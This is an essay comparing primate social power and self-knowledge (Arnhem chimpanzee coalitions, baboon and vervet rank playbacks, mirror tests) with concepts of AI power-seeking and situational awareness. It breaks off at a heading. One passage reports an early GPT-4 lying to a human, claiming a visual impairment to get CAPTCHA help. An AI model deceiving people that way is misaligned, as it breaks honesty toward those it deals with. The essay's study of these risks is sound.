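# Social power and self-knowledge in nonhuman primates, and what they imply about power-seeking AI

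## What counts as modelling power and what counts as knowing oneself

In writing on AI risk, power-seeking means an AI system's attempts to gain or keep control over resources, people or its own continued operation, usually because control would help it achieve its other goals. Monkeys and apes also compete for power by fighting for rank, recruiting allies and hiding things from their superiors, and experimenters have studied for more than fifty years how much they know about themselves. This evidence bears on a claim by Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. She calls situational awareness "plausibly a precondition for successful misaligned power-seeking", because a model may need a sophisticated grasp of its own situation before it can make plans that actually disempower humans. Situational awareness is, roughly, a model's knowledge that it is a model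 and of whether it is in training or in use.

Hadshar's claim covers only *successful* power-seeking, and she measures success by the disempowerment of humanity, so a chimpanzee who toppled a rival without thinking about himself would not refute it. She also makes the claim in an appendix that she says is not a comprehensive review. Primate studies can, however, test the broader idea behind it, that an agent cannot pursue power in an organised way unless it knows what it is.

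### Strategic awareness and situational awareness

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes power to be something that helps many different agents pursue many different aims. Agents with very different final goals would therefore have reason to seek it, a thesis that philosophers call instrumental convergence. For Carlsmith, an AI system has strategic awareness when it plans with a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and their environment. As a rough test, the system could say about as well as a human what more computing power would do for it, or "what would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off". AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does not qualify, because its model covers only the game. A text predictor with a rich model of the world would also lack strategic awareness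 unless it used that model to plan.

Carlsmith treats strategic awareness as a matter of degree and does not require any particular machinery inside the system. A system qualifies if what it does is close enough to planning with such a model that the difference does not affect predictions of its behaviour. This matters for primates because nobody can inspect their inner workings directly. The social counterpart of strategic awareness is power modelling, which means representing who can get what from whom, and how that would change if ranks or alliances changed. This is a much lower standard than Carlsmith's, which is human performance.

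Hadshar pairs Carlsmith's strategic awareness with her own situational awareness in a table that maps his premises onto hers. She warns that the two lists are closely related but not identical, and these two concepts differ a lot. Strategic awareness is knowledge of what power would bring, while situational awareness is an agent's knowledge of itself. A scheduling program could work out that administrator rights would let it finish more of its jobs, and plan to get them, without knowing that it is a neural network or that engineers test it. Conversely, a chatbot could describe its own training in detail and never make a plan.

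Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, give the more exact definition of situational awareness. A model has it if it meets three conditions:

1. It knows in technical detail how developers build, train, test and deploy models like it, for example as well as a human engineer does.
2. It can recognise which of those stages it is in at present, wherever the stages differ enough for anyone to tell.
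3. Its knowledge on both counts is self-locating, meaning that the model knows these facts to be about itself, here and now.

They explain the last condition with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take daily medication for a serious illness. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might know how models of its type could score well on a safety test but not use that knowledge, because it does not connect "models of this type" with the answer it is about to give.

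Philosophers have argued over such cases since the 1970s, and several of the best known appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). In one of John Perry's examples, a bear attacks one of two hikers while the other looks on. The hikers agree on every fact about the scene, including which of them is being attacked, yet the victim curls into a ball and the onlooker runs for help. They act differently because each knows which hiker he is.

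A dominance hierarchy poses the same problem. Two baboons could have identical maps of their group's ranking, and the lower-ranked one would still have to give way where the higher-ranked one need not. So each animal must somehow connect the map to itself, and Carlsmith's test questions, both phrased in the first person, also require this connection. The connection may be minimal. An animal that always perceives the group from its own place in it may need no mental label for itself, much as a person can duck a ball without first working out whose head it is heading for.

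### Grades of self-knowledge

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, treat selfhood as a matter of degree. At the low end they put the ability to distinguish sensory changes caused by one's own movement from those caused by the world, which any complex moving animal needs. Self-tracking, the grade just above this, matters most for social competition. An animal with this ability keeps track of its current rank, position, strength and allies to guide its actions, without thinking about itself as a subject. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, notes that a monkey has to know whether a branch will bear its weight before it lands there, and whether it is strong and skilled enough to win a fight before it starts one. He concludes that all animals need a self-concept, though that is a strong term for the abilities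 in these examples.

Recognising one's own body is a further step. De Waal reports that on sunny days chimpanzees use his sunglasses as a mirror, opening their mouths and feeling their teeth with a finger while they watch the reflection. Birch and colleagues describe the ability behind such behaviour as awareness of one's body as an object that persists in the world, which they distinguish from awareness of one's own mind.

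Metacognition is monitoring one's own knowledge or confidence and acting on the result. A traveller uses it when she is unsure of her platform and goes back to the departure board. An ape would be using it if it looked into containers before choosing one, but only when it had not seen where the food went. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) says that a language model benefits from "knowing what it knows" because it can then give calibrated answers, meaning that about 70 per cent of the answers it calls 70 per cent likely are right. None of these examples requires seeing oneself as a thinker with a history.

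Reflective self-knowledge means thinking about oneself as an object: what kind of being one is, what one knows and wants, and how one came to be that way. A politician does this when she asks herself whether she wants office for its own sake or for what she could do with it. The highest grade that Birch and colleagues describe, awareness of oneself as the continuing subject of a stream of experiences, comes close to this. They count it as a form of metacognition, in a broader sense of the word than the one used here, and they find very little evidence that animals apply their understanding of other minds to themselves in this way.

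The term "situational awareness" is applied to AI systems, and it overlaps with the reflective grade because it includes knowledge of what one is and where one came from. Ngo and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4 that reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told a human that it needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, because of a visual impairment. The model applied a fact about itself to its next move, which is a small instance of self-locating knowledge. The episode does not show whether it knew it was being tested. Ngo and colleagues describe situational awareness as a matter of degree that behaviour can reveal, and as unrelated to awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. A chimpanzee with equivalent knowledge would know that it was a chimpanzee in a zoo, how zoos breed and keep chimpanzees, and whether a keeper was watching.

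Animals may reach these grades roughly in order, but an AI system could reach them in a different order. A language model that has read thousands of papers on machine learning might be able to explain its own training long before it could reliably track how much of its budget it had spent.

### Testing knowledge of rank and knowledge of self

An animal's dominance rank is its place in an order that fieldworkers usually work out from one-sided encounters, by noting who threatens, who gives way, and who gets to the food first. A coalition is two or more individuals acting together against another in a conflict, so an animal's rank can depend on its allies as well as its strength. Any animal can learn from its own defeats whom to avoid. Third-party knowledge, which some researchers call triadic awareness, is knowledge of how two *other* individuals rank against each other or whether they are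 friends. An animal without it cannot tell which ally would help against which opponent.

Watching fights is a poor way to detect third-party knowledge, because an onlooker also reacts to posture, noise and the risk of injury. In a playback experiment, the researcher hides a loudspeaker near a listener and plays recorded calls of known individuals in a sequence that simulates an encounter. The control sequence fits the existing hierarchy and the test sequence violates it. In *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, 16 monkeys heard simulated attacks by a dominant animal on a subordinate and by a subordinate on a dominant. They looked towards the speakers about 60 per cent longer when the attack went against the rank order (p = 0.039). The listener's own rank had no detectable effect on looking time. This is moderate evidence, because the sample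 was small and looking times varied much more for the reversed sequence. It shows only that the monkeys paid more attention to a rank reversal, not whether they could use what they had noticed.

Other versions play two sounds at once from different directions. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a methods primer, includes a test in which Barbary macaque mothers heard their own infant's scream from one side and another infant's from the other, and looked longer towards their own infant's. The design removes differences in motivation, because each mother hears both calls in the same state. But it is hard to set up, and doubts remain about exactly what the listener perceives.

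The usual test of self-recognition is the mark test, which measures whether an animal uses a mirror to find a mark on a part of its body that it cannot otherwise see. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced it in 1970 with four wild-born chimpanzees. *Simian Selves* places his experiment within a longer history of mirror experiments. In the standard procedure, as described in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, the animal first lives with a mirror for a time, and may stop treating the reflection as another animal and start inspecting itself. The experimenter then marks the animal's face under anaesthesia and returns the mirror after it has recovered, and the animal passes if it touches the marks.

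Mirror tests depend heavily on their controls. Animals touch their faces anyway, and critics once attributed apes' responses to the after-effects of anaesthesia, so the experimenter has to show that the animal touches the marked spot more with a mirror than without one. De Waal adds that the mark must be purely visual and that the animal must not have been trained to respond to it. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, observe that most earlier studies left out a control condition and used very few animals, all or nearly all of them captive. They ran 135 tests on 51 wild chacma baboons with a laser pointer, whose spot of light an animal can see but not feel.

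### What a dissociation can show

A single animal that has ability A but lacks ability B refutes the claim that A requires B. Psychologists call such a case a dissociation. It refutes the claim only for the level of A that the animal shows. For example, an animal that keeps track of others' ranks without recognising itself would show that this much knowledge of power can exist without self-recognition. It would leave open whether self-recognition helps, and whether a more ambitious use of power, such as a long campaign against watchful opponents, requires it.

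The argument also depends on two findings, and either can be wrong. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that an animal has A and 70 per cent sure that it lacks B should be only 56 per cent sure that it has A without B, if the two judgments are independent.

Failing a test is usually weaker evidence than passing one, because an animal can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability. It may not care about a paint mark, it may avoid looking another face in the eye, or it may rely on smell. Humans fail as well. In rural Kenya, only two of 82 children passed the mark test or even attended to the mark, which *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* links to culture or to little experience with mirrors. In *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) describe a clearer example from their own work on the cleaner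 wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. After visiting the mirror, 37 of 38 fish scraped a brown throat mark that resembled a parasite, but none of ten scraped a blue or green one. If the team had started with blue marks, they would have concluded that the species lacks self-recognition.

Tests of language models can also underestimate what they can learn. Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one named Pangolin that always answers in German, and then asked the models to respond as that chatbot would, without mentioning German. The models failed almost completely when training repeated each description in the same words, but succeeded far more often when it included many paraphrases. The failure was due to how the training presented the facts, and would have been a bad guide to what models of that size could learn.

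An animal may also pass the mirror test for simpler reasons than self-knowledge. De Waal doubts the fish result because the mark sits under the skin and may irritate, and because scraping is a fixed habit in many fish. Others suspect that an animal at a mirror notices only that the figure moves when it does, so it could link the image to its body without having a mental picture of itself. Kohda and colleagues responded by showing fish photographs, which do not move, and the fish attacked pictures of strangers but not pictures of themselves. Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, replied that some unknown mechanism might still explain this, and that a mental image of one's face would be only a small part of self-awareness. He is right on the second point, but the first objection could be made to any experiment.

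A language model may likewise answer questions about itself correctly without knowing itself. Ngo and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 85 per cent of a set of hard questions about its own architecture and training. Part of that score could come from reading what people write about language models, just as the amnesiac could read about himself in the newspaper without knowing that he was the subject.

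The main alternative to social modelling is the behaviour-rule explanation, on which an animal responds to observable cues by learned or evolved rules and represents no minds or relationships. A vervet might have learned that one monkey's threats come before another's screams, and look up when the order is reversed. Comparative psychologists have often preferred such accounts under Morgan's Canon, the principle that when several explanations fit, one should choose the one with the "lower" mental faculty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives two objections. It is often unclear which explanation is simpler, and Michael Tomasello and Josep Call complained that the rule account of chimpanzee behaviour needs a new rule for each new result. A good experiment puts animals in a situation they have not met before, where the two explanations predict different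 behaviour.

The same standard of proof must apply to an animal's knowledge of its group and its knowledge of itself. A sceptic who uses Morgan's Canon to explain away a monkey's behaviour at a mirror should be equally strict about its apparent knowledge of rank, and may conclude that it has neither ability. A more generous reader may conclude that it has both. The evidence supports a dissociation only if, by the same standard, the animal shows knowledge of its group but fails a test of self-knowledge that it had a fair chance of passing.

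## Three male chimpanzees and the alpha position at Arnhem Zoo, 1976 to 1980

Between 1976 and 1980, the top rank among the male chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands changed hands four times. In *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees*, de Waal (1986) argues that alliances decided these changes more than fighting strength did. If he is right, the males needed to keep track of who supported whom, which raises the question of what they also needed to know about themselves.

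Four adult males, nine adult females and at least ten younger animals lived in the colony. They spent eight months of the year on an island of nearly a hectare and the winter in a heated hall. De Waal measured formal rank by the pant-grunt, a panting call that a subordinate gives while it lowers its body and looks up at a dominant chimpanzee. He used this call because it goes in only one direction between any two chimpanzees, while fights and access to food are much less consistent.

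### Open and closed coalitions

Yeroen, the oldest male, held the top rank at first. In the summer of 1976 Luit, who ranked second, stopped pant-grunting to him and began to challenge him with noisy displays. All the adult females took Yeroen's side. Nikkie, the third and much younger male, helped Luit against the females but never attacked Yeroen. De Waal calls this an "open" coalition, as opposed to a "closed" one, in which two males act together directly against the third.

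Yeroen fought back partly by collecting supporters. *At least Nixon kept his nuts* (de Waal, 1998) describes the old male dropping out of a tree during a confrontation and writhing on the ground, screaming, while he checked who was coming to comfort him. If enough of the group gathered, especially if the senior female, Mama, was there, he went back to the fight he had seemed to be losing. But after several months he submitted to Luit with pant-grunts, and later to Nikkie as well.

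Luit and Nikkie then competed every day to sit with Yeroen, the deposed alpha, and groom him, and each tried to keep the other away. After about a year Yeroen joined Nikkie in a closed coalition against Luit. Almost all the females supported Luit by then, but he could not withstand two males. Nikkie became alpha and depended completely on Yeroen to keep the position.

### Why the strongest male can end up alone

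Yeroen could have allied with Luit, the stronger male. In *Frans de Waal on the human primate*, de Waal explains why an old male in the same position chose a young challenger instead. A reigning alpha would have given the old male a few benefits, but a challenger who rose with his help gave him far more leverage. De Waal calls this the paradox that "strength is weakness", meaning that the strongest of three parties tends to drive the other two together.

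The idea goes back to a theory of three-member groups that the sociologist Theodore Caplow published in 1956. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates it mathematically. Caplow assumed that strengths add up and that each member wants to control as many of the others as possible. Suppose the three are unequal and no one is stronger than the other two combined. The middle member then has no reason to join the strongest, who would dominate him inside the pair. The weakest gains by joining either of the others, and Caplow's assumptions do not determine which he will prefer.

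William Gamson's theory of 1961 does settle it, by supposing that partners expect to divide the gains in proportion to their strength. Take three animals with strengths 5, 4 and 3, any two of which can defeat the third:

| Coalition | Combined strength | Share of the stronger partner | Share of the weaker partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 4/9 (44%) |
| 5 and 3 | 8 | 5/8 (63%) | 3/8 (38%) |
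| 4 and 3 | 7 | 4/7 (57%) | 3/7 (43%) |

If three animals have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and partners split what they win in proportion to strength, the strongest would do best with the weakest as partner. But the weakest would get 3/7 with the middle animal and only 3/8 with the strongest, and the middle animal would get 4/7 with the weakest and only 4/9 with the strongest. The two weaker animals would therefore pair up and leave the strongest out.

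People behave roughly like this. Shenoy reports a board-game experiment by Vinacke and Arkoff in which three players with strengths of 4, 3 and 2 could agree to join forces and share a prize. The two weaker players paired up in 59 of 90 games, the weakest and the strongest in 20, and the two strongest in only 9. In the other two, nobody formed a coalition.

Luit fits the role of the 5, since de Waal judged him definitely stronger than Yeroen and at least as strong as Nikkie. But the arithmetic omits the females, whose support mattered at Arnhem, and assumes that the weakest partner receives his 3/7. The board-game players could agree on the split beforehand, and the experimenters treated an alliance as permanent once it had formed, whereas Yeroen had no guarantee of his share or of a lasting alliance.

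### The end of the coalition and the death of Luit

In Nikkie's first year as alpha, Yeroen benefited from the arrangement and mated nearly twice as often as either Nikkie or Luit. When Nikkie approached a female in oestrus (sexually receptive), Yeroen enlisted Luit against him, and when Luit approached her, Yeroen enlisted Nikkie. At the end of 1978 the two younger males suddenly stopped helping Yeroen against each other, which de Waal interprets as a "nonintervention treaty". Over the following year both mated more often than Yeroen, and the distribution of matings differed significantly between the two periods (p < 0.01).

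On 4 July 1980 Krom, a female in oestrus, was in a tree, and the three males were sitting under it. When Luit climbed towards her, Yeroen screamed at him and held out a hand to Nikkie for support. Nikkie walked away. Yeroen then jumped on Nikkie from behind and bit him in the back.

Two days later the males fought in their night cage, where nobody saw them. Nikkie had deep wounds on many fingers and toes, Yeroen had lost several nails and the tip of a toe, and Luit had a single scratch. Nikkie now behaved like the loser and Luit was the dominant male. De Waal concludes that Luit had hardly fought, and that he rose because the coalition that had kept him down no longer existed. The only other explanation is that Luit beat both rivals by himself, which de Waal thinks Luit was physically unable to do.

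Luit held the alpha position for ten weeks. Nikkie grovelled to him, while Yeroen gave him only a few soft pant-grunts and kept trying to get back together with Nikkie. When Luit and Nikkie walked together, Yeroen followed them and screamed. The keeper tried to separate the males at night, but if Yeroen and Nikkie got into the same cage, Luit became very excited and sometimes attacked her through the bars. Yeroen reacted the same way if Luit and Nikkie did. After about seven weeks the staff let the males choose where to sleep.

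During the night of 12 to 13 September the others wounded Luit so badly that he died the next evening, after more than three hours of surgery. He had lost several toes and both testicles. Nikkie had no injuries and Yeroen only superficial ones. De Waal infers that they attacked together, because neither could have done this alone without being seriously hurt himself. Yeroen pant-grunted to Nikkie again on 14 October, for the first time since July, and the fourth male, Dandy, took Luit's place as their common rival.

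### What the counts can and cannot show

The evidence includes counts as well as anecdotes. Fred Ruoff, a student, recorded joint displays by the top three males in the outdoor season of 1979, before the violence. When no female was in oestrus, Yeroen and Nikkie performed 66 per cent of the 111 joint displays, and Luit and Nikkie performed 14 per cent. When one or more females were in oestrus, Luit and Nikkie's share rose to 30 per cent of 107 displays (p < 0.01). Luit and Nikkie were also the only pair whose balance of friendly to aggressive contact shifted in those periods, and it became friendlier. So Nikkie sided with Yeroen over rank but moved towards Luit over mating.

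De Waal also tracked the bond between Yeroen and Nikkie for six years in three ways. One was how often each of them intervened in the other's conflicts, which reached 55 per cent of all the interventions the two males made in the months before their big fight. Another compared interventions for and against the partner:

(pro − con) / (pro + con)

This index runs from −1, when a male always opposes his partner, to +1, when he always supports him. It stood at 0.67 before the fight, or about five supporting interventions for every opposing one. The two males also sat within two metres of each other in 53 per cent of samples taken at five-minute intervals, about as often as one would expect of a mother and her juvenile offspring. All three measures fell after the fight, and the drops in support and in time together were statistically significant. For a while after Luit's death, the two spent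 84 per cent of their time together.

These figures support the claim that Luit rose when the coalition weakened, but they do not show that the males understood it. The significance tests also treat each display or mating as an independent event, although the same few animals produced all of them. With only three males, one male's quirk could account for much of the pattern.

Formal rank also differed from influence. Except during Luit's first period as alpha, Yeroen received more pant-grunts from the females and young than any other male did, even in years when he pant-grunted to Nikkie. De Waal reads this as a sign that Yeroen still ran the group behind the scenes. It could equally be a habit the females and young kept from his years as alpha.

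The record is weakest on the fatal fight, which nobody witnessed. Some veterinarians suggested that the others had surprised Luit in his sleep. De Waal thinks this unlikely because blood covered the floor, walls and wire roof, which suggests a long struggle. He writes that there is "no way of knowing" whether the attackers meant to eliminate a rival or lashed out in frustration at their own loss of status. His phrase for the event earlier in the same paper, "political murder", is therefore an interpretation by an observer who already saw the colony in political terms.

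De Waal objects to academics' contempt for single events, and points out that only one American president has ever resigned. One clear case can indeed show that chimpanzees are capable of something. But the Arnhem case lacks a comparison in which the same animal faces the same event with different relationships around it.

### A controlled test in the Budongo forest

Such a comparison exists for one part of the story, the ability to work out who will side with whom. Wittig, Crockford and colleagues (2014), in *Triadic social interactions operate across time*, tested 16 wild chimpanzees, nine of them adult females, in Uganda's Budongo forest. They waited until a subject had fought with another member of its community and the two had separated without making up. About two hours later on average, they played the subject two aggressive barks from a loudspeaker hidden about 25 metres away. The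 barks were those of a third chimpanzee who had been absent from the fight.

Each subject heard the same recording twice, after fights with different opponents. The barking animal was a bond partner of the recent opponent in the test condition but not in the control condition. Bond partners were animals that had been friendly with each other for at least six months. Because the sound was identical, any difference in response had to come from what the subject knew about the relationship between the other two.

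Subjects looked towards the speaker for longer, and moved away from it more often, when the bark came from a friend of their opponent. This held whether the two friends were mother and offspring (eight subjects; p = 0.039 for looking and 0.016 for moving away) or were unrelated or only distantly related (eight subjects; p = 0.023 and 0.031). Bonds between friends who were not close relatives lasted only about a year on average, so the chimpanzees could not have relied on family resemblance or lifelong associations. How well the subject got on with the barking animal had no detectable effect. In the following hour, subjects were also less likely to meet the barking animal if it was their opponent's friend.

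Subjects who heard the friend may have expected the opponent to turn up too, since friends travel together. Wittig and colleagues tried to rule this out with five chimpanzees, who heard a peaceful call from the opponent's friend and, about an hour later, a bark from the same friend. The chimpanzees moved away more after the bark (p = 0.016), although both calls indicated that the friend was near. This evidence is useful but weak, because the sample was tiny and the subjects may have been warier the second time for other reasons, as the peaceful call always came first.

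A behaviour rule could still explain this. A chimpanzee might have learned to avoid the angry companions of anyone it has just fought. But that rule includes a fact about two other individuals, so the chimpanzee would still have third-party knowledge, and the only dispute would be about how it stores and uses that knowledge. Wittig and colleagues leave open whether the memories involved are explicit or implicit.

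The experiment supports one part of de Waal's account by showing that chimpanzees connect their own quarrels with other animals' friendships over a period of hours. It does not test whether they can plan to change those friendships. Moving away from an opponent's dangerous ally takes less foresight than breaking up an alliance. Luit and Nikkie each seemed to attempt the latter by keeping the other away from Yeroen.

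### Coalitions among wild males

Similar triangles occur in the wild. In 1983 Toshisada Nishida described one among the three adult males of a group in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania. The second male overthrew the alpha with the help of the third, who had earlier supported the alpha. Nishida called this side-switching "allegiance fickleness", and de Waal compares it to Yeroen's strategy.

Kazuhiko Hosaka's *A Rival Yesterday Is a Friend Today* (Pan Africa News, 1995) describes a later struggle that he followed at Mahale. A male called Ntologi had been alpha for nearly 12 years when Kalunde and Nsaba drove him out together in February 1991. Ntologi never pant-grunted to the victors. He stayed away from the other adult males and mostly wandered alone, as de Waal thought a male in Luit's position might have done given the space. Kalunde became alpha and kept his place by playing Nsaba off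 against another strong male, Shike. In December 1991 Shike fell fatally ill and could no longer keep up with the group, and Kalunde began to lose ground to Nsaba. In January 1992 Ntologi reappeared and took back the top rank. He then allied with Kalunde against Nsaba.

That alliance lasted more than three years. Kalunde sometimes groomed Nsaba or even joined him in attacks on Ntologi, but he always returned to Ntologi's side. Hosaka interprets this as Kalunde showing that he was ready to change partners. Hosaka also suspects that Ntologi had realized from distant calls that his rivals had fallen out. The Budongo experiment makes this more plausible, but nobody tested Ntologi himself. Like de Waal at Arnhem, Hosaka had to infer the animals' intentions from the order of events.

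The clear rank order at Arnhem may also be unusual. Hayaki, Huffman and Nishida found that adult males at Mahale, apart from the alpha and the youngest, rarely pant-grunted to one another. A wild male may therefore have to judge many of his relationships from less obvious signs.

Long-term records from Gombe National Park in Tanzania show that coalitions can benefit male chimpanzees. *The Social and Reproductive Behavior of Male Chimpanzees in Gombe National Park*, a dissertation, reports that low-ranking males with a central position in the coalition network were more likely to rise in rank. That position did not predict how many offspring a male sired, but the effort he put into grooming did. *Building bonds between chimpanzee males leads to more offspring, study shows* (ASU News, 2021) describes a different Gombe analysis, which began with 56 births between 1980 and 2014 for which the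 father was known. After accounting for a male's age, rank and relatedness to the mother, it found that bonds between males lead to more offspring. Neither result shows whether a male knows why his alliances help him, because natural selection or simple learning could favour males who groom the right partners without understanding why.

Captivity probably made Luit's death more likely, because he had nowhere to run, but it does not fully explain the killing. The males had slept in the same quarters for nearly 800 nights without a fight, and lethal attacks on former leaders also happen in the wild. National Geographic's *In Rare Killing, Chimpanzees Cannibalize Former Leader* (2017) reports that a community at Fongoli, in western Africa, killed a male who had once led it.

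### What each male had to know about himself

All three males needed self-tracking. Yeroen went back into a fight when he had enough supporters and collapsed when he did not, so his behaviour depended on his own support at that moment. When he held out his hand to Nikkie, he treated Luit's approach to Krom as a loss to himself and Nikkie as someone who could prevent it. The Budongo subjects had to do something similar, because whether a bark from the same animal was a threat depended on whom they had just fought. None of this requires an animal to think about what kind of being it is.

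Yeroen's choice of partner may have required him to understand his own place in the balance of power. On de Waal's account, he joined Nikkie because Nikkie would depend on him and Luit would not. To reason that way, Yeroen would have had to estimate his own value as an ally and imagine how each male would treat him once in power. But both males courted him for a year, and he may have drifted towards the one whose company brought him more matings. When those matings became scarce, frustration alone could explain why he attacked, though de Waal thinks Yeroen was monitoring a "deal". To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have had to change what each partner offered and see whether Yeroen switched before he experienced the difference, which was not possible at Arnhem.

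De Waal suggests that Luit may have realised from experience that his strength was also his weakness. This would be a belief about himself, that being the strongest made him a target. The evidence is that Luit seemed very nervous and accounted for only one of the 19 matings that observers recorded during those weeks. But he could have been just as nervous without that belief, from seeing his two rivals sitting together. His wish to sleep beside them does not show that he was unaware of the danger. If he had stayed away, they would have been alone together, and he had protested every time that happened.

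De Waal defends his political reading of the apes with an argument from evolution. On a page at Emory University he writes that when two closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to explain both in the same way. The shared explanation need not include human politicians' ability to reflect on who they are and why they want office. De Waal thinks politicians probably unconsciously apply the elementary strategies they share with chimpanzees. If so, a person may also form and break alliances without reflecting on himself, and the similarity between the species gives no reason to think that chimpanzees reflect on themselves.

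Nothing the males at Arnhem did required reflective self-knowledge. But chimpanzees as a species pass the mark test, so the Arnhem observations cannot show that power modelling occurs without self-recognition. A stronger test would need an animal that knows its group's hierarchy well but does not recognise itself in a mirror.

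## Baboons that know the ranks of others but do not recognise themselves in a mirror

Chacma baboons, large, mostly ground-living monkeys of southern Africa, are the clearest case of a species that seems to know a great deal about rank yet does not recognise itself in a mirror. Researchers tested knowledge of rank in Botswana and mirror recognition in Namibia, and no baboon has taken both tests. Combining the results is reasonable because both populations live in groups with several adult males and a strict rank order, but it assumes that baboons in the two countries have similar abilities.

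### A ranking of families

The Botswana baboons live in the Moremi Game Reserve in the Okavango Delta. Seyfarth and Cheney (2007), in *Primate social knowledge and the origins of language*, describe a group of about 80 animals, including 20 to 25 adult females. Most males leave as young adults, while females stay for life alongside their mothers, sisters and daughters. Such a family, traced through the mothers, is a matriline. A daughter takes a rank close to her mother's, so whole families rank above or below one another. If letters stand for families and numbers for their members, the order runs:

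A1 > A2 > B1 > B2 > B3 > C1

The lowest member of family A therefore outranks the highest member of family B. Susan Frith writes in *The Pennsylvania Gazette* that a female's rank depends on her allies, not her size or age. A family can lose its position if it loses members.

Baboons can hear this order in each other's calls. A baboon gives threat-grunts only to animals that rank below it, and screams or fear-barks only to animals that rank above it. Each animal also has a distinctive voice. A listener who hears B1 threat-grunt and C1 scream has heard an ordinary quarrel, because B1 outranks C1. If she hears C1 threat-grunt and B1 scream, the calls contradict the hierarchy.

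### Simulated rank reversals

In 1995 Cheney, Seyfarth and Joan Silk played grunts and fear-barks from a hidden loudspeaker to simulate quarrels. Females looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when the calls contradicted the real ranks than when they matched them. In one such sequence, C3 grunted and the higher-ranking B2 gave a fear-bark. The researchers also played a version in which A1, who outranks both, grunted as well. B2 could then be barking at A1, which fitted the hierarchy, and the females looked for less time. Both versions included C3's grunt and B2's bark, so neither an unusual caller nor an unusual pair of voices can explain the longer looks.

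Bergman, Beehner, Cheney and Seyfarth extended the method in a 2003 paper in *Science*. They recorded 19 adult females and combined one female's threat-grunts with another's screams to simulate three kinds of fight between animals unrelated to the listener. In the first, the dominant animal threatened the subordinate, as usual. In the second, a female threatened a higher-ranking member of her own family, and in the third, a member of a higher-ranking family. Frith reports that listeners looked towards the loudspeaker for an average of about 1.4 seconds when the fight fitted the hierarchy, 2 seconds when the reversal was within a family and 4.2 seconds when it was between families. Bergman told *Scientific American*, in *Baboons Recognize Complex Relationships*, that a baboon pauses and looks "just as you might if you didn't quite believe what you had just heard".

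The difference between the second and third results suggests that baboons classify one another by individual rank and family at once. If a baboon kept only a single list of females by rank, she should react equally whenever two neighbours on the list changed places. The experimenters could test this because they used both large and small families, which let them hold the distance in rank constant. In their illustration of the design, the third-ranked female threatens the second, who is in her own family, and the sixth threatens the fifth, who is from another family. Both reversals involve a single step in rank, but the listeners reacted more strongly to reversals between families.

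A reversal between families also has larger consequences. If two sisters swap places, only their own family is affected, but if a female defeats a member of a higher family, the rest of both families are likely to change places too. "If the whole hierarchy is upset, it could upset you, too," Cheney told Frith. So the longer look may reflect these consequences as much as greater surprise. But a listener could only tell that the consequences were larger if she knew which family each caller belonged to. The longer look is also unlikely to come from baboons having heard more reversals within families, because ranks within families are as stable as ranks between them.

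### How much the listeners know

The gap between 1.4 and 2 seconds was not statistically significant, which weakens the case for a two-level ranking. In *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, Christèle Borgeaud, Erica van de Waal and Redouan Bshary point out that baboons may not track ranks within families at all. Bergman's team took the weak reaction as a sign that listeners knew reversals within families mattered less. The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that the same data count against a two-level ranking. They have a point, since a baboon that knew only the order of the families would have behaved the same way, though that would still be third-party knowledge.

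It is also unclear how baboons store this knowledge. Twenty females make 190 possible pairs, and 25 make 300. A baboon could learn who threatens whom separately for each pair, but a ranked list would need far fewer entries. Seyfarth and Cheney favour something like the list, and argue that a listener can judge any pair by the same rule, including pairs with an animal that has just joined. The direct test would be to play a quarrel involving a newcomer whose rank the listener could only infer, but the playbacks they describe do not include one. Seyfarth and Cheney are less consistent about whether listeners understand callers' minds, and the looking times fit both of their accounts. In 2007 they wrote that baboons assess callers' motives. They had earlier told Frith that listeners' responses seemed to depend mainly on "learned behavioral contingencies" rather than on any appreciation of motives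 or beliefs.

The vervet playbacks followed the same basic design. Vervets are smaller African monkeys that also live in ranked matrilines, and Borgeaud and her colleagues built the recordings from the calls of all 26 adult females in three South African groups. Each recording contained two aggressive calls and then a victim's distress call. The listener always ranked two places from the nearest caller, and the callers always ranked two places apart. The top female, for instance, heard the third-ranked female attack the fifth in the control and the sixth attack the fourth in the reversal. The two trials were at least a day apart, and their order varied between subjects. Listeners looked longer after a reversal, for 4.25 seconds on average against 2.6 seconds in the control.

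A simpler rule could explain this. High-ranking females rarely scream, so a vervet might look up whenever one does, without comparing her rank with anyone else's. Borgeaud and colleagues reply that looking time did not rise with the rank of the screaming animal, and that the three females who looked longer in the control had heard high-ranking victims in the reversal, who should have held their attention if the rule were right. With only 16 subjects, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence against the rule. The 1995 baboon control is a better answer, because the same female gave the same alarmed call whether or not the listeners looked longer. The vervet study also does not settle the dispute over two levels, because the team did not know the monkeys' family trees.

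### Laser marks in the Namib

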